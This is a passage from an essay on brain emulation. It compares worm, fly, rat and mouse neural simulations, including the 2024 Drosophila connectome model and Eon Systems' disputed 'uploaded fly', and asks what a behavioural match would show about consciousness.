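Cao argues that what a thing has to do limits what it can be made of. A bicycle chain has to be strong and flexible, so nobody could make one from Swiss cheese. The more precisely we specify a neuron's job, the fewer materials can do it.

If neurons exchanged only electrical pulses, a silicon chip with a few wires might replace one. But if the exact chemistry mattered, according to McLean, the chip would have to detect every kind of neurotransmitter at every point on its surface, work out what each molecule would have done inside the cell, and make new neurotransmitters to send out, probably by recycling the ones it received. The only way to do all this might be to build a neuron.

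This is a serious difficulty for replacing a living brain's neurons with chips one at a time, because each chip's living neighbours need real chemicals. A simulation of the whole brain avoids it, since the neighbours are simulated too and a stored number can take the place of a burst of neurotransmitter. Whether the number does the neurotransmitter's job depends on how we describe the job. If the job is to make the next cell more likely to fire, a number can do that to a simulated cell. If the job is to bind to a particular protein, only something chemically similar can do it.

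Functionalists can't simply choose the coarser description. Putnam argued for multiple realizability by pointing out that octopuses seem to feel pain, although their nervous systems are very different from ours. McLean replies that octopus and human pain have similar effects, such as making the animal avoid harm, but that this doesn't show they feel the same. A functional role coarse enough for an octopus and a person to share may leave out much of what the pain is like, while a role that fixed every detail of the feeling might belong only to creatures with brains very like ours. A functionalist could accept that the details depend on the finer role and still hold that being in pain at all depends on the coarser one.

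### The worm

*C. elegans* has 300 neurons, and in 1986 it became the first animal with a complete connectome, or wiring map. The map combined images of several worms and recorded about 5,000 chemical synapses, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Later maps of individual worms showed that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Since these worms behave similarly, a model presumably needn't copy every synapse exactly to reproduce the behaviour they share.

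The OpenWorm project set out in 2011 to simulate the whole animal. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project estimated others from related channels in other species. Its simulated neurons can make a simulated body crawl, but the body doesn't send signals back to the neurons, and the simulated worm can't yet follow a smell or learn.

BAAIWorm, which another team introduced in 2024, closes this loop. It models 136 of the 300 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel and compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long. The team compared five of the model neurons with electrical recordings from living worms and used those five to set the properties of the rest. They adjusted the strengths of the connections, which they hadn't measured, until the neurons' activity rose and fell together roughly as it does in real worms. The simulated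 worm then zigzagged towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. When the team removed the synapses or the neurons' branches, the worm no longer moved forward properly, so the movement depended on the simulated nervous system. But this is only one of a real worm's behaviours, which also include sleeping, mating and learning to avoid harmful smells.

A third group ignored the wiring and trained artificial neural networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms. The networks could predict the neurons' activity for up to about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Even a network that succeeded might have learned the patterns in the activity without learning the mechanism that produces them.

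### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly model in Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, has far more neurons than BAAIWorm but describes each of them much more coarsely. It includes 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections, which come from electron microscope images of an adult fly's brain. Every neuron obeys the same two equations:

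d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52))/20

d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/5

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage in millivolts, *g* is its input, and *t* is time in milliseconds. Without input, *v* stays at −52. If it reaches −45, the neuron fires and *v* returns to −52. Each synapse from a firing neuron then adds 0.275 to the next neuron's *g*, or subtracts 0.275 if the firing neuron is inhibitory. Solving the equations shows that 162 excitatory synapses must act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

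Software predicted from the images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. Most of the remaining numbers came from earlier experiments and models. The team adjusted only the 0.275 value, using what was already known about the fly's response to sugar. The model ignores the neurons' shapes, their direct electrical connections, hunger and other internal states, and long-range chemical signals.

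A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in one run out of 100. The model's success therefore depends on the fly's actual wiring, not just on a large network of neurons.

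The team then activated 106 types of neuron in the model, one at a time, and used light to activate the same types in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would move the proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore correct for 95% of the types, while predicting no movement every time would have been correct for 87%. Across all 164 tested predictions, the model was correct 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this experiment.

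Some of the successes were surprising. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that activating them would discourage a fly from extending its proboscis in response to sugar, unless the sugar was strong enough. Tests with weak and strong sugar solutions confirmed both predictions in living flies.

The failures help show how much detail a model needs. The model's neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting them has no effect, and the model missed a type of neuron that probably moves the proboscis by inhibiting an inhibitory neuron. It also misjudged a type that seems to rely on neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that the model leaves out. Connections and simple spikes carry enough information to predict a good deal about two reflexes, feeding and grooming, but even these reflexes depend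 partly on chemistry.

### The fly announced as an upload

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks around a sandpit, stops to clean its antennae and eats a piece of banana. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and said its behaviour was 91% accurate. The 2024 study reported the same figure, but for individual types of neuron and a few reflexes in a brain without a body.

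Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more cautious. The team connected the 2024 brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events such as touching sugar into activity in the model's sensory neurons. It then uses the activity of a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body, to make the body walk forward, turn, groom or eat. The team set by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. Other programs, which researchers had trained to imitate real flies, control the legs' movements. The flickering visual neurons in the video have little effect on what the fly does.

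The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that almost any signal, even the output of a random number generator, can look like a fly's behaviour if it is fed to a body that can already walk. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants researchers to compare the model's internal activity with a living fly's. Similarly, a display can show the right time because someone is feeding it a list of times, so we have to look inside to find out whether it is a clock.

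Zeleznikow-Johnston makes the same complaint more concretely, arguing that a script with three rules (groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward) would have produced much the same video. In a living fly, the brain sends commands to the ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, where some 15,000 neurons turn them into steps. Eon's model has none of these neurons. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly, made without copying a brain, that walks and flies realistically under the control of a neural network trained to copy real flies' movements.

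These critics are right that the video is poor evidence of a copied brain. But the brain model may still contribute to the fly's behavior, since its connections link taste and touch to the neurons that trigger eating and grooming. Researchers could test how much it contributes by shuffling the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did in the model without a body, and seeing whether the fly still finds its food. Andregg later told a reporter that there are different levels of uploading. Zeleznikow-Johnston answers that if this fly is a partial upload, so are the 2024 brain model and every other model that uses anatomical connections.

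### Rat, mouse and human brains

No one has mapped a whole mammalian brain synapse by synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest such map of a mouse's brain covers a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. The largest human map covers less than a millionth of the brain, and by 2025 researchers had fully checked only 104 of the neurons in the map. Modellers of mammalian brains therefore have to invent most of the connections.

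The Blue Brain Project's 2024 model of part of a rat's cortex contains 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its neurons are far more detailed than the fly model's, with realistic branches and ion channels. The project placed 60 types of cell at the densities anatomists had measured, connected them where their branches came close together, and then removed connections until the number of synapses was realistic. The model's spontaneous activity resembled that of a living rat, and the timing of its responses to simulated whisker movements was realistic to within milliseconds. But very different combinations of connections and cell properties can produce similar activity, so this match doesn't show that the model works as the rat's cortex does. The model also lacks a body and the rest of the brain, so it doesn't predict a rat's behavior.

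A model published in 2025 takes the opposite approach. It is a neural network trained on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. It can predict how the neurons will respond to new films, but it isn't based on the mouse's wiring.

Engineers have also used large clusters of graphics processors to run networks that approach the human brain in size. These runs test the computers more than they test any theory of the brain, because the neurons are simplified and there is no human connectome to supply the connections. Even for a network the size of a mouse brain, memory is now a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. One modern chip could update such a network of simple neurons in real time, but the network would need one or two terabytes of memory and the chip has less than a third of a terabyte.

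| | Neurons in the model | What researchers measured | What they assumed or fitted | What the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | 136 of 300 | wiring, cell shapes, electrical recordings from five neurons | strengths of connections, properties of most neurons | zigzag movement towards a chemical |
| Fly brain | 127,400 | wiring of a whole brain | identical neurons that are silent at rest | feeding and grooming reflexes, 91% of 164 tests |
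| Embodied fly | about 140,000 | the same wiring, the shape of the body | links between brain and body | no measured comparison with living flies |
| Rat cortex | 4.2 million | types and densities of cells | nearly all individual connections | patterns of activity, but no behaviour |

All of these models respond to inputs, so they aren't recordings, but none responds to the full range of inputs as a brain does. The fly brain model comes closest, but only for taste and for touch on the antennae. It has also partly passed a stricter test, in which its makers interfered with neurons in the model and in living flies and compared the results. The model predicted that silencing any of six types of neuron would make a fly less likely to extend its proboscis to water, and that silencing five other types would not, and it was right about nine of the eleven. Kanai and Ma would require this kind of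 agreement for every part of the brain and every intervention.

### What a perfect match would show

If a model behaved exactly like a fly in every situation, researchers could remove one detail at a time, such as the glia or the neuropeptides, and find out which ones the behaviour depends on. The model would also disprove the claim that only living tissue can produce a fly's behaviour. Biological naturalists who expect silicon to fall short in behaviour would then have to say that it falls short only in feeling.

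It wouldn't show that the model felt anything. Andregg says nobody knows what the virtual fly's experience is, but nobody knows what a living fly's experience is either, or whether it has any. Human experience is better understood, because people can describe what they feel. But, as Mikula pointed out, an accurate model of a human brain would give the same descriptions simply because it was accurate.

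Experiments on how much detail a model needs have the same limit. Suppose a model of a human brain replaces the chemistry of adenosine with a number that makes neurons less excitable as the day goes on, and the model slows down, complains of tiredness and falls asleep at the right times. Researchers could conclude that the rest of the chemistry makes no difference to how a tired person behaves. A functionalist would say it makes no difference to how tiredness feels either. A biological naturalist could answer that the feeling is part of the chemistry, and no further test of the model's behaviour would decide between them.
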